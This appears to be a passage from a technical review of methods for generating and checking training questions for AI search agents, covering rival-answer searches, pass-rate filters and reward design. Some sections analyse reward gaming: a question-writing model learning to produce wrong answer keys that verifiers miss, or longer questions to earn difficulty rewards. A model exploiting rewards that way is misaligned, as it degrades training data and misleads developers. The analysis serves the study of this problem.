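If 30% of the clue sets that reach the attacker's final search still have one rival, and the attacker misses 40% of those rivals, then 12% of all sets pass with a rival. The 70% with no rival also pass, so about 15% of the sets that pass are ambiguous, half the original share. A second attacker with the same miss rate would reduce this to about 6% if its failures were independent of the first one's, but attackers that use the same search engine will tend to miss the same pages.

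Another gap arises because the attacker tests the list of clues before a model writes the question and obscures the names that are too revealing. If that makes a clue vaguer, the question can fit a rival answer that the original clue ruled out. Running the attacker again on the finished question would close this gap with little extra computation.

Zhu and colleagues measured the check's effect by building two equal-sized question sets, one with the attacker and one without, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on each. The scores are percentages.

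| Test set | Without the attacker | With the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, 200 questions | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH, the Chinese counterpart | 24.5 | 26.8 |
| GAIA, text questions only | 55.3 | 57.6 |
| xBench-DeepSearch | 67.0 | 68.3 |

Three of the four scores rose slightly. The gains were about seven of BrowseComp-ZH's 289 questions and two or three of GAIA's 103 text questions, and chance could produce differences this small. The check may have removed few bad questions, or the bad questions may have done little harm. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many of the unchecked questions had several answers. They reviewed 100 finished questions by hand but did not separately count rival answers that the check had missed.

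### The checks in Glasseek and Bathys

Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, plan for a unique answer before writing the question. The system divides clues into core clues and distractors. Each core clue must fit a minimum number of candidates, so that no single clue identifies the answer, but together the core clues must fit only the target. Distractors are also true of the target but fit even more candidates. They lead the solver in unhelpful directions and don't help identify the answer.

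The system then replaces entities in the clues with descriptions, entities in those descriptions with further descriptions, and so on, which produces a tree. Pang and colleagues require all the clues together to identify the target, but they don't require each description to identify a single entity. In the film question, without the date 1969, the clue about Charlie Croker also fits Mark Wahlberg, who played him in a 2003 remake. The solver then has to test both actors against the other clues, which makes the question harder, but the answer is still 2012 unless Wahlberg has made a film with both Hardy and Oldman.

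This also makes the check harder. If every description fitted only one entity, a verifier could confirm the steps one by one. When several descriptions fit more than one, it has to check combinations of entities, and three descriptions that fit four entities each produce 64 combinations.

Bathys, which Chen and colleagues based on Glasseek's method, adds a condition on pairs of clues. A question has three or four main clues, each leading to an entity directly linked to the target. Together, the clues must leave only the target as a possible answer, but any two must leave at least two different answers. Hardy and Oldman are also both in *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* (2011), Hardy and Caine in *Inception* (2010), and Oldman and Caine in *The Dark Knight* (2008), so no two actors are enough to identify the answer. The condition rightly counts answers rather than films. Hardy and Oldman are also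 both in *Lawless*, but that came out in 2012 as well, so a solver that chose it would still match the key.

The condition guarantees that every clue is needed when there are three clues, but not when there are four, because three of the four might identify the target on their own.

Both systems check the written question as well as the planned clues.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
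|---|---|---|---|
| What the search for rivals tests | The clues, before a model writes the question | The written question | The written question |
| Further test of the answer | Consistency checks | A strong model must solve the question from scratch and match the key | An agent attempts a solution before it sees the key |
| Response to a rival | Add a clue | Restore a clue or chain of clues that excludes it | Restore a missing fact, and discard the question if repairs keep failing |

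Solving the question from scratch gives a second chance to find another valid answer. In the example where 15% of accepted questions were ambiguous, suppose a solver picks either of the two valid answers equally often and always answers the unambiguous questions correctly. Half of the ambiguous questions are then rejected because the solver's answer doesn't match the key, and the ambiguous share falls to about 8%. But if the solver tends to choose the better-known entity, it will usually miss the ambiguity when that entity is the key.

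Chen and colleagues hide the key from their uniqueness agent until it has searched for other possible answers. This seems wise, since an agent that knows the key can easily use its search to confirm it. They also do not pass a question while any candidate remains unresolved. Even so, they claim uniqueness only "within the inspected candidate scope", which describes what any such search can establish more accurately than an unqualified claim would.

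Neither paper reports how many questions failed the search for rival answers or how many needed repair. Pang and colleagues report that one finished collection has 4,448 questions, but not how many were drafted to produce it. Bathys stores the repair history of every accepted question, so its developers could work out how often repairs were needed. Those figures would help show whether the attacker almost never finds a rival. If so, the questions might be excellent, or the attacker might be searching badly. Including some questions with a known second answer would distinguish the two.

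### Searching a closed collection

A search for other correct answers can be complete if the collection is small enough to list. *K2-Horizon* (2026) generates questions from a stored snapshot of Wikipedia. A program lists every entity in the snapshot that satisfies the question's final relation. If there is more than one, the system adds attributes that are true of the intended answer and of none of the others on the list. Each attribute must also fit many other entities, so that it doesn't identify the answer by itself.

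This check doesn't depend on an attacker happening to find a rival answer, but the list is limited by the relations that the program can recognize. A rival can also exist outside the snapshot, just as the second director in SynthKGQA's film question was missing from the older graph. This matters less for training if the solver searches the same snapshot, as it does in K2-Horizon, because the solver will seldom find a rival that the program could not. The solver could still give a rival from memory, and the grader would mark that answer wrong.

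BMGQ is less thorough than its formal condition suggests. The system first runs a model on the question several times and accepts the key at once if most runs give it. This agreement shows that the key is the most popular answer, but not that it is the only one that fits. If most runs disagree with the key, the system splits the question into separate conditions, turning "early 2020s" into the years 2020 to 2023, for example. It then compares the key with the answers that the runs proposed, marking each condition as a match, a partial match, unknown or a contradiction. It keeps the question if the key has the highest score.

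This rule can reject a competing answer just because little is known about it. Suppose a small airline satisfies all five conditions, but the evidence covers only four. The airline scores lower than Japan Airlines, and the question passes even though it has two correct answers. Continuing to search when a condition is unresolved, as Bathys does, avoids this error but rejects more questions.

Human annotators checked a random sample of BMGQ's questions for contradictions, wrong answer keys and other answers that fit, and passed 87% of them. Qiu and colleagues say the failed questions typically had clues that were too abstract or not restrictive enough. The true share of ambiguous questions may be higher than the review suggests, because the annotators also had to find another answer that fit before they could mark a question as ambiguous.

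### Accepting several answers

A rival answer can also be added to the key. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, did this for 49,938 questions from three existing datasets. Five search agents answered each question 16 times, for about 4 million attempts in total. A model removed answers equivalent to the key, and the system ignored any agent that never reached the key on a given question, since that agent might be unable to solve it. This left 208,829 attempts whose answers differed from the key. Four verifiers, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then judged whether the evidence in each attempt supported its answer.

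Only 19,529 attempts, about 9%, passed. Most disagreements with a key were therefore unsupported, and a system that accepted every alternative would reward many errors. But the attempts that passed gave 19.0% of the questions at least one additional answer. In MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, the share was 27.6%. Some of these additional answers may be wrong, since the verifiers are also models. The method surely misses other valid answers too, because it finds only those that one of the five agents reached.

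The solver then trains on the longer list. If at least one of its answers is on the list, its reward is

reward = 1 − α(1 − F1)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the penalty for an imperfect list. F1 combines precision (the share of the solver's answers that are on the list) with recall (the share of the list that the solver found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

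In the vaguest version of the film question, 2005, 2008 and 2012 are all on the list. A solver that answers only 2008 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. With α at 0.4, its reward is 0.8, the same as for answering only 2012. If 2012 were the sole key, answering 2008 would earn only 0.1, the fixed reward for a wrong answer in the right format. A solver that lists six years, including the right three, has an F1 of 0.67 and a reward of 0.87, while the exact list earns 1. A solver can therefore gain by adding guesses at this value of α. A larger α increases the penalty for wrong guesses, but also for giving only one of the three correct answers.

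A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged an F1 score of 48.4% on four multi-hop test sets, compared with 46.2% for a 32-billion-parameter agent trained on single answers. F1 favours a model that has learned to list alternatives, so part of the lead may come from the scoring method.

### Asking for the complete list

A question can also explicitly ask for every answer. In *DEEPAMBIGQA*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) created 3,600 such questions from Wikidata and Wikipedia. Half contain a name shared by several things. For each question, a program writes a plan of steps, such as finding a film's cast and then the films that those people directed, and runs it on the graph. If the name is ambiguous, the program runs the same plan for each thing the name could mean.

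One question is which films cast members of *City of God* directed. For the 2002 film, the plan returns two titles, including *The Dead Girl's Feast*. For a 2011 film with the same name, it returns four others, including *Lucifer*. A question writer that had read only about the 2002 film would have stored two answers and marked the other four wrong. On average, an ambiguous question in the set has 3.3 readings and 10.3 answers.

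Checking such a list is harder than checking one answer. Three annotators reviewed 90 questions of each kind. They judged the answers correct for 91.6% of the unambiguous questions. For the ambiguous questions, the annotators saved effort by checking only the entities that share the name, not the answers that follow from each, and judged the entities correct for 91.2%. The second figure is therefore little evidence of whether the full lists are right.

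The annotators also agreed less about the ambiguous questions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.774 for the unambiguous questions and 0.534 for the ambiguous ones. Kappa is very sensitive when nearly all the verdicts are the same, so a small change in raw agreement can lower it a lot. If each annotator judged about 91% of the items correct, the two values correspond to raw agreement of roughly 96% and 92%, a difference of about four questions in 90. Even a small drop is notable, though, because the annotators had the simpler task.

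Solvers also have difficulty producing complete lists. GPT-5, a leading model when Ji and colleagues ran their tests in 2025, had a precision of 0.91 on the ambiguous questions but a recall of 0.48, and it produced the exact list only 13% of the time. On the unambiguous questions, its recall was 0.71 and it produced the exact list 21% of the time. Newer models should do better, but a reward that requires the exact list will still give a weak solver very little to learn from. Partial credit helps if the stored list is complete. If it isn't, the most thorough solver loses precision when it finds a correct answer that is missing from the list.

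Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata has gaps and can lag behind events, so even a program that runs every plan correctly may return an incomplete list. For most training questions, it is easier to add a clue that excludes a known rival answer than to show that a list is complete. Complete lists are more practical where an official register exists, such as a list of a prize's winners or a parliament's members.

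## Telling a hard question from a wrong or trivial one

A question with a single, well-supported answer can still teach the solver nothing. If all eight attempts match the key, or none do, they all get the same reward and GRPO can't learn from them. Developers measure each question's pass rate, the share of attempts that match the key, and keep the questions in the middle of the range. *DE-Venus* (2026), which describes a framework for selecting training data, notes that this method assumes every candidate question has a verified answer. Generated questions don't come with one, so a low pass rate can mean either that the question is hard or that its key is wrong.

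### What a run of failures means

Suppose 15% of the candidate questions have wrong keys. The solver matches the key on 20% of its attempts at a sound question and on 2% of its attempts at a question with a wrong key, and all attempts are independent. The chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.8⁸, or 17%, for a sound question and 0.98⁸, or 85%, for one with a wrong key. Sound questions with eight failures make up 14.3% of the pool, and questions with wrong keys and eight failures make up 12.8%. If all eight attempts at a question fail, it therefore has a 47% chance of having a wrong key.

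| Questions kept | Share of sound questions kept | Wrong keys among the questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100% | 15% |
| No matches in eight attempts | 17% | 47% |
| At most one match | 50% | 26% |
| At least one match | 83% | 3% |
| At least two matches | 50% | 0.4% |

A developer who looks for hard questions by picking those with the lowest pass rates will collect faulty ones. Requiring at least one answer to match the key removes most of the faulty questions, but also 17% of the sound ones.

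That loss falls mainly on the hardest questions. Suppose the solver has a 35% chance of a match per attempt on half of the sound questions and a 5% chance on the other half. The average is still 20%, but requiring one match discards 3% of the easier half and 66% of the harder half.

The 2% figure is reasonable for accidental errors, such as a misread digit, but too low for errors that the solver shares with the question writer. If the solver matches wrong keys on 30% of its attempts, 94% of the wrong keys get at least one match, and questions with wrong keys make up 17% of those kept, slightly more than before filtering. The filter therefore works best on the errors that harm the solver least, since a wrong key that no attempt matches gives every attempt a reward of 0.

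Pass rates from a few attempts are also unreliable for individual questions. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared difficulty decisions based on 32 attempts with a more thorough reference and found that 6.7% disagreed. A method that stops sampling once the result is clear reduced the disagreement to 4.9%, using an average of 20.3 attempts. The trained models' accuracy changed by less than 0.8 points. A developer can probably tolerate this noise when choosing a training set, but one question's pass rate doesn't establish whether its answer key is correct.

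### Invalid questions in R-Zero

*Questioning the Questions* (2026) measured the same selection effect in R-Zero, which keeps questions on which the solver's answers partly agree. The researchers sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, judge whether they were valid. The share of invalid questions grew over the rounds and was higher still among the questions that passed R-Zero's filter. By the fifth round, only 27.64% of those were valid. Sampling error could shift this figure by six points or more, but most of the solver's training questions would still be invalid. The filter keeps both hard and ill-posed questions because both divide the solver's answers.

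The researchers then built two training sets of 1,273 questions each. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. One set also had 507 invalid questions, and the other had repaired versions of them, on the same subjects and as close as possible in difficulty. *Questioning the Questions* concludes from the results that invalid questions contribute to the solver's decline. The comparison is firmer evidence of harm than the falling key accuracy that R-Zero's developers reported, because the two sets differ mainly in the validity of those 507 questions.

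### The closed-book test

A search agent learns little about searching from a question that it can answer from memory. A closed-book test finds these questions by asking a model to answer them without documents or tools, and the system discards any that the model answers correctly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this test to remove questions whose answers probably appear often on the internet.

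The closed-book test removes sound questions by design, including many with reliable keys. If a model remembers the same answer that the question writer found in a document, the model's memory and the document both support the key, although both may go back to the same source. Wrong keys mostly survive, because a model rarely remembers a wrong answer that came from a misreading. For example, if 15% of the keys are wrong, and a model can answer 30% of the sound questions from memory but matches only 2% of the wrong keys, the test raises the share of wrong keys to about 20%. A closed-book test therefore needs another check after it to remove the wrong keys.

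Testing whether a model can answer a question without searching can also discard questions because of lucky guesses. If the model guesses at random, a yes-or-no question will pass half the time when the model gets one attempt, but only one time in 16 when it must fail all four attempts. Repeating the test catches more memorized answers, but it also removes most questions with only a few possible answers.

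### The five stages of REDSearcher

*REDSearcher* (2026), from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and two universities, describes a way to build difficulty into a question instead of inferring it from a solver's failures. The system starts from a graph of linked facts and uses two measures, the first of which is treewidth. Treewidth describes how tightly the unknowns in a question depend on one another. A chain, such as "A is the father of B, B is the father of C", has a treewidth of 1, because a solver can work through it one link at a time. One of the paper's examples asks for the 1990 gangster film whose director cast his own daughter as the main character's daughter. That question has a treewidth of 2, because the film, the director and the actress each depend on the other two.

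As a rough estimate, the work grows as

*N* × *d*^(*k*+1)

where *N* is the number of steps, *d* is the number of candidates at each step and *k* is the treewidth. With three steps and ten candidates, a chain requires about 300 units of work and a question with a treewidth of 2 requires about 3,000.

The second measure is the smallest number of documents that together contain all the necessary facts. A complicated question is still easy if one page answers all of it.

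A wrong key doesn't raise either measure, so both avoid the main weakness of pass rates. But they describe the solution the question writer planned, and a solver may find a shortcut. The finished questions therefore go through five checks, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources.

1. A language model attempts the question without tools, and the system removes the question if the answer is correct. This loses sound questions about familiar subjects and those that a model can guess.
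2. A program enters the question into a search engine and removes it if the key doesn't appear in the snippets, or short extracts, of the top 50 results. This can lose sound questions that require the solver to identify a person or place before searching for the answer. It can also lose questions whose sources use another name for the answer.
3. A verifier compares the question with the evidence that the writer collected, and the system removes clear contradictions. A sound question can fail here because one source has a misprint or because the verifier misreads a deliberately vague clue.
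4. A strong search agent makes several attempts, and the question survives if at least one attempt gives the key. This loses sound questions that are too hard for the agent or take too many searches.
5. The system examines the successful attempts and discards the question if the agent found another plausible answer. This loses sound questions when the alternative only appears to fit.

The second stage works against the aim of making questions hard. The questions are meant to be hard because their facts are scattered over several documents, but this stage keeps only those for which a direct search brings up the answer. It is also a weak check on some keys, since "1931" could easily appear in one of 50 snippets unrelated to an Alderby library. The third stage removes contradictions but can let through a clue that the evidence doesn't mention, such as the claim that George Smith's store turned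 Duhamel into a trading hub.

One of the sample questions shows how the closed-book test can miss an easy question. It describes a record-pressing plant by its distance from the host city of the 2016 Olympics, a disease outbreak, the founder's name and a record by a garage-punk musician. It then asks for the plant's name, adding that it combines the Portuguese word for "vinyl" with the name of a South American country. The answer key is "Vinil Brasil". A model that knows some Portuguese can work this out from that hint and the reference to the Olympics, without using the other clues.

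The uniqueness check covers only successful attempts, but rival answers are more likely to be the final answers of failed attempts. The solver that answered "David Ruffin" to "Temptations singer" failed because its answer did not match the key, so the check would not count that answer as a rival.

DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open-weight model, answered about 40% of the finished questions correctly. The questions are therefore hard, but some of the model's failures may come from faulty questions, since human annotators passed only just over 85% of a sample. For reinforcement learning, the developers remove questions that are too easy or too hard and add a verifier agent that runs its own searches. Human evaluators found that this agent cut the error rate by 90%, which would turn an error rate of 15% into 1.5%.

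### Using a stronger solver

*SearchArt* (2026), from Huawei's cloud division, states that a question with no successful attempts may be either too difficult or invalid. Its filters are meant to separate the two by changing the solver.

After a program and a model have removed malformed questions, a baseline model attempts each remaining question several times closed-book, and the question advances only if every attempt fails. The same model then makes several attempts with search tools. The system gives priority to questions the model answers correctly no more than half the time, including those it never solves. A stronger agent attempts these questions. The system keeps a question if the agent matches the key at least once and otherwise discards it, because the system can't establish that the question has a solution.

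This sequence has no snippet check, so it can keep questions whose answers a direct search would miss. It also does not separately check the attempts for rival answers, so the question "Temptations singer" would pass if a stronger agent picked Otis Williams, the answer in the key, in one of several attempts.

In the worked case, suppose the stronger agent solves sound questions on half of its attempts and still matches wrong keys on 2%. Requiring at least one match in eight attempts keeps 99.6% of the sound questions instead of 83%. Wrong keys still make up 2.6% of the questions kept, because either agent accidentally matches about 15% of them at least once. With the stronger agent, a developer can require two matches and still keep 96% of the sound questions. This stricter rule reduces wrong keys to 0.2% of the questions kept.

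Comparing a weak model's results with a strong model's can also help identify bad questions. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that questions a strong model always fails are often ambiguous, mislabelled or unsuitable for this kind of training, for instance because they require extreme numerical precision. When a weak model does better than a strong one, the answer key is often wrong. The researchers suspect that the weak model memorized the same faulty question and answer during earlier training.

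The *Beam Model Technical Report* draws a similar conclusion. Its filter keeps a question if the strong model's pass rate is at least 12.5 percentage points higher than the weak model's, or if the weak model never solves it. As worded, the second condition also admits questions that neither model solves, which are the most suspicious.

These comparisons need many attempts. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving a question, the nominally weaker one will be ahead about 40% of the time after eight attempts each, so a small lead for the weaker model is poor evidence of a wrong key.

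Failed attempts are more informative when a developer looks at what the solver answered. *Magistral* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral AI, samples 16 solutions to each mathematics problem. It removes the problems that are too easy or never solved, then discards those where most of the solutions agree with one another but not with the key. This catches wrong keys that a capable solver can correct, but it also discards sound questions on which most solutions share a mistake. The solver has the most to learn from those questions.

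The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a more careful version, which collects answers marked wrong that occur more than once and has a model compare each with the key. If the model prefers the alternative, the key is probably wrong. If neither answer satisfies the question, the question is contradictory, and if both do, it is underspecified. For "Temptations singer", David Ruffin and Otis Williams would both fit, so this comparison could find an ambiguity that would look like difficulty from the pass rate alone.

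### Measuring difficulty by search depth

In SearchMaster, Tan and colleagues measure difficulty by how many searches a successful attempt needs. They argue that a 50% pass rate does not show whether the solver had to search several times or just found a simple fact half the time.

One model both writes and solves the questions. It can search a stored collection of about 15 million documents, open a document and find an exact phrase in it. To build an evidence chain for a question, it picks an entity in a random document, searches for a connected document, finds a new entity or fact there and continues from that. It then writes a question that should require the whole chain and should not be answerable from any single document. For the Alderby library, a chain could lead from Ruth Hale to the Marsh Street Library and then to 1931.

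The writer produces eight candidates from each starting document, and each candidate goes through four filters:

- The tool-use filter rejects questions that the writer produced with too few searches or document openings.
- The format filter requires a question, an answer and a chain with at least two pieces of evidence.
- The validity filter rejects questions that the verifier judges invalid, unsupported or illogical.
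- The closed-book filter removes questions that the verifier can answer without tools.

The solver then makes eight attempts at each question that passes. If some succeed and some fail, the system finds the successful attempt with the fewest different search queries. With *h* as that number, the writer's reward is

reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × min(*h* ÷ 10, 1)

If three attempts succeed after 4, 7 and 12 searches, *h* is 4 and the reward is 0.52. Because *h* is the minimum, one quick success is enough to show that the question has a shortcut. The reward stops rising at ten searches, so the writer gains nothing by making the solver search longer than that.

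| Outcome for the question writer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Too few searches or document openings | −0.5 |
| Incomplete format | 0 |
| Invalid, or answerable without tools | 0.1 |
| Valid, but all attempts fail or all succeed | 0.2 |
| Valid, and some attempts succeed | More than 0.2, up to 1 |

A further penalty discourages the model from opening too many documents. It begins when the model opens more than 1.5 documents per search and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at 2.5 documents per search. Without the penalty, both roles opened more and more documents during training. In late attempts with at least twice as many openings as searches, 56.3% of the extra openings were of documents the model had already seen.

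The search-depth reward can be high for a question whose key is wrong. Suppose a successful attempt is equally likely to take any number of searches from 1 to 20. If six attempts succeed, the shortest takes about 3 searches on average, but if only one succeeds, it takes about 10. A question with a wrong key that one attempt matches by accident can therefore appear to need a deep search. Because the system trains the solver only on the highest-reward question from each document, it is more likely to select these questions. The validity filter is the main protection against them.

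A separate model, GLM-5, judged the questions. By its labels, the evidence chain and training together raised the share of questions that needed several documents from 24.2% to 78.6%. The share that leaked the answer or lacked support in the evidence fell from 28.7% with the simple prompt to 15.8% with the chain and 6.4% after training. Each setting produced 10,000 questions from the same 1,000 documents, so sampling error is small, but all the figures depend on GLM-5's judgment. The labels also don't cover whether another answer fits the question or whether the documents are true.

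To test each component, Tan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model in several ways and measured its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard search questions with a fixed document collection.

| Training | Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|
| None | 30.12% |
| Basic self-play, with a reward based on pass rate | 45.18% |
| Basic self-play with the evidence chain | 53.25% |
| Basic self-play with the search-depth reward | 52.89% |
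| Both | 57.71% |
| Both, with the penalty for opening documents | 60.24% |

Basic self-play used the same filters and accounts for half of the total gain. The evidence chain and the search-depth reward each added about 8 points, more than the choice of test questions is likely to explain. The penalty's 2.5 points amount to 21 questions and could be due to chance. During training, the shortest successful attempt settled at two or three searches under the reward based on pass rate, but stayed between eight and ten under the search-depth reward. The search-depth reward evidently keeps the questions search-intensive, though some of that depth could come from the accidental matches.

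### What the question writer earns for an unsolved question

A filter removes bad questions after they are written, whereas a reward changes which questions the writer produces next. The most important difference between the systems is the reward the writer gets when every attempt to answer a question fails.

In Search Self-play, Lu and colleagues set the reward at 1 − *p*, where *p* is the pass rate, so a question that nobody solves earns 1 if it gets through RAG verification. Liu and colleagues use a bell-shaped reward in SPICE:

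reward = exp(−(*p*(1 − *p*) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of the solver's results. It peaks at 0.25 when half the attempts succeed, which gives a reward of 1. When all attempts fail or all succeed, the variance is 0 and the reward is exp(−3.125), or about 0.04. One success in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.37.

The last two columns of the next table show each reward for the worked case, with eight attempts and pass rates of 20% for sound questions and 2% for questions with wrong keys. These values hold if the question has passed the system's other checks and, for SearchMaster, if the shortest successful attempt takes five searches.

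| System | Nobody solves it | Half the attempts succeed | Average for a sound question | Average for a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search Self-play | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| SPICE | 0.04 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| SearchMaster | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Under the Search Self-play reward, the writer earns more for a wrong key than for a sound question whenever the wrong key passes verification, so it will tend to learn to make the errors the verifier misses. SPICE's reward strongly discourages wrong keys, which may partly make up for its lack of a separate check on the key. SearchMaster compromises by giving an unsolved question 0.2, which is more than the 0.1 for a question the verifier has found invalid but less than the reward for any question the solver sometimes answers.

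None of these rewards penalizes an error that the solver shares. If the solver's answers match a wrong key half the time, SPICE gives the writer the full reward.

Liu and colleagues compared four rewards for the question writer, using the same 4-billion-parameter starting model. The scores are average percentages.

| Reward | Mathematics | General reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero: 1 − *p* | 48.2 | 30.8 | 40.7 |
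| Threshold: 1 if some attempts succeed and some fail, otherwise 0 | 48.6 | 31.6 | 41.4 |
| R-Zero: highest when half the answers agree | 50.0 | 33.9 | 43.6 |
| SPICE: highest when half the answers match the key | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

The first row of the table, in which rewarding failure seems to give the worst results, is doubtful evidence. Its scores on all 11 benchmarks are identical to those that Liu and colleagues report elsewhere for the complete Absolute Zero system, which trains on coding tasks, so the row may not come from a version of SPICE with a different reward. Their descriptions of this reward also differ. The main text defines it as one minus the pass rate, while an appendix adds that impossible tasks receive no reward.

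The other three rows suggest that it helps to favour questions the solver gets right about half the time, since the threshold reward treats one success in eight the same as four in eight. They provide less evidence about wrong keys. R-Zero's reward depends on how much the solver's answers agree, so a question with a wrong key could earn the maximum reward if half the attempts agreed on the true answer. R-Zero's reward still scored only 1.3 points below SPICE's.

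A writer can also earn a difficulty reward for questions that require no more reasoning. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) found that R-Zero's questions became harder mainly because they became longer. In Dr. Zero, Yue and colleagues removed the incentive to write impossible questions, but *Dr. Free* (2026) points out that a writer in such a system may still skip searching and ask about an answer already in its starting passage.

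*Dr. Free* describes a system that drops the difficulty reward and calculates the writer's reward without using the solver's attempts. The solver's failure to match a wrong key therefore neither raises nor lowers that reward, so wrong keys can be found only by checking them against the evidence.

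## When the evidence is missing or out of date

A wrong key can pass every check if the collection lacks the document that would show that it is wrong. The collection may lack part of the support for the answer or a document that names a rival answer, or the facts may have changed since the system retrieved its pages. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, came across all three problems when they tried to support questions from four existing test sets with ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million web documents that NVIDIA assembled for training language models.

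### Three gaps

One question asks which months from 2020 to 2023 meet a condition in a US gasoline-price series. The key includes August and September 2023, but the table in the collection stops in April 2023. If a question writer had asked the same question using that table, the key would have left out those two months. Checking that key against the collection would not reveal the omission, because the table would support every month listed, a verifier reading the table would produce the same list, and a search of the collection would find nothing to add.

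A missing rival answer is just as hard to notice. Another question asks how many of Louisa May Alcott's siblings also had Anna Alcott Pratt as a sibling. The key is 2 because the source data list only sisters, but other documents record a brother who lived for two days. If a collection lacked those documents, every verifier would confirm the 2, and an attacker looking for other answers would find none. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues fixed the question by changing "siblings" to "sisters".

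The third example concerns a fact that changed. The question asks how many times the author of *Negotiating with the Dead*, Margaret Atwood, has been shortlisted for the Booker Prize. The key is five, which was right until 2019, when she was shortlisted again for *The Testaments*.

Even well-known datasets often have gaps in their supporting evidence. *ConRAG* (2026) checks whether the names that link the steps of a multi-hop question appear in the documents meant to support it. In MuSiQue, 312 of 2,066 questions (15%) had at least one link that failed this test, compared with 1.4% in 2WikiMultiHopQA. Matching names is a rough test because it can fail a document that uses a different name for the same person, or pass one that mentions both names without connecting them.

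### Why "not found" does not mean "false"

A search may find no support for a claim because the claim is false, because the collection has no document about it, or because the search missed the document. Suppose 85% of the claims in a batch of draft questions are true. The collection has a supporting document for 80% of the true claims, and a search finds that document 60% of the time, so the search confirms 48% of the true claims. Even if the search never confirms a false claim, about 75% of the claims it doesn't confirm are true.

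The same reasoning applies to rival answers, so Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues don't count a failed search for or against a candidate. As in Bathys, a question can't pass while a plausible rival is unresolved, and only a document can settle whether the rival fits.

Search tools also show only part of a collection. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave search agents a tool that returned five documents per search and only the first 512 tokens of each. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer appeared only after the first 512 tokens of the documents that contained it. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

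When a retrieval tool cuts off a page, it can cause a wrong answer key as well as a failed search. Chen and colleagues describe a question about how many publications an author has. The answer is seven, and the evidence is the author's own list. If the tool cuts off the list after the fourth entry, a question writer will count four, and so will any verifier that uses the same tool. The system should record whether it retrieved the whole page, so that a checker doesn't mistake missing text for missing evidence.

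A single search can miss nearly all the supporting documents. When Chen and colleagues used each full question as the search query, BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by matching words, placed only 1.2% of the supporting documents in its top five results. The best neural retriever, which compares meanings rather than words, placed 14.5% there. Agents do much better because they search repeatedly with different queries, but even GPT-5 with that neural retriever found only 79% of the supporting documents.

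Dead links cause a different problem. Chen and colleagues had a model list web pages supporting the answers to 1,142 questions. For 137 of the questions, at least one page could not be downloaded, in some cases because the model had invented the address, and the researchers dropped all 137. A system that kept such questions might use only the pages it had and leave a clue unchecked. It might also store an error message or a login page as evidence, and a verifier would then report that the evidence doesn't support the claim.

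A searching verifier may still give an answer when the evidence is missing. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on questions from BrowseComp-Plus after removing every supporting document and leaving the misleading ones. The models correctly answered 26.1% of the questions from memory in at least one of four attempts, but only 6.2% when they could search the depleted collection. The remaining documents included many that resembled the missing ones, so an ordinary gap in the evidence would probably lower accuracy less. Even so, the result suggests that a key shouldn't be replaced just because several searching verifiers disagree with it, since they may all have followed the same misleading documents.

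### A fixed snapshot or the live web

A system can write, check and solve questions using either a stored snapshot or the live web, and the source can differ for each step.

| Task | Fixed snapshot | Live web |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Covers facts only up to the snapshot's date | Covers recent facts, but a page can change before the check |
| Checking | Anyone can repeat the check, but rivals outside the snapshot stay hidden | A search can reach more rivals, but may return different pages next time |
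| Solving | Every attempt has the same documents, with no search fees | The solver practises on real search results, but may find a newer answer than the key |

BrowseComp-Plus shows how much work a good snapshot requires. The original BrowseComp has 1,266 questions and answers but no supporting pages. Chen and colleagues gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3, which searched for a page to support each clue. Fourteen students then marked the passages that supported the clues and judged whether those passages together were enough to answer the question. If they weren't, the students searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. To make searching difficult, a program added pages from Google searches on parts of each question. The final dataset has 830 questions and 100,195 documents.

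The main benefit is that developers can tell a failed search from missing evidence. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25 and 93.5% when it received all the supporting documents. People reviewed the questions it still got wrong and confirmed that the documents were sufficient. On the live web, nobody could be sure whether a solver failed because it searched badly or because the page had disappeared.

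Reading the documents also exposed faults in questions that people had written. One question asks for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor are different people with the same name. Another asks for the username of a story's author, although the story credits three usernames.

The snapshot lost a third of the original questions, and the losses weren't random. For example, Chen and colleagues removed 42 questions that depend on distances from Google Maps, which a stored page can't replace. The checking took over 400 hours, or about 24 minutes for each question given to the students. At that rate, checking a training set of 20,000 questions would take about 8,000 hours.

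The collection also favours the existing keys because o3 was given each answer and searched for pages that supported it. Human checking didn't catch every error. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found a BrowseComp-Plus question that calls Moana Carcasses of Vanuatu a former head of state, when he was prime minister and therefore head of government. Developers can add documents later, and *RIVO* (2026) added 30,206 to the collection. But each addition can also introduce a rival answer, which is a reason to check the keys again.

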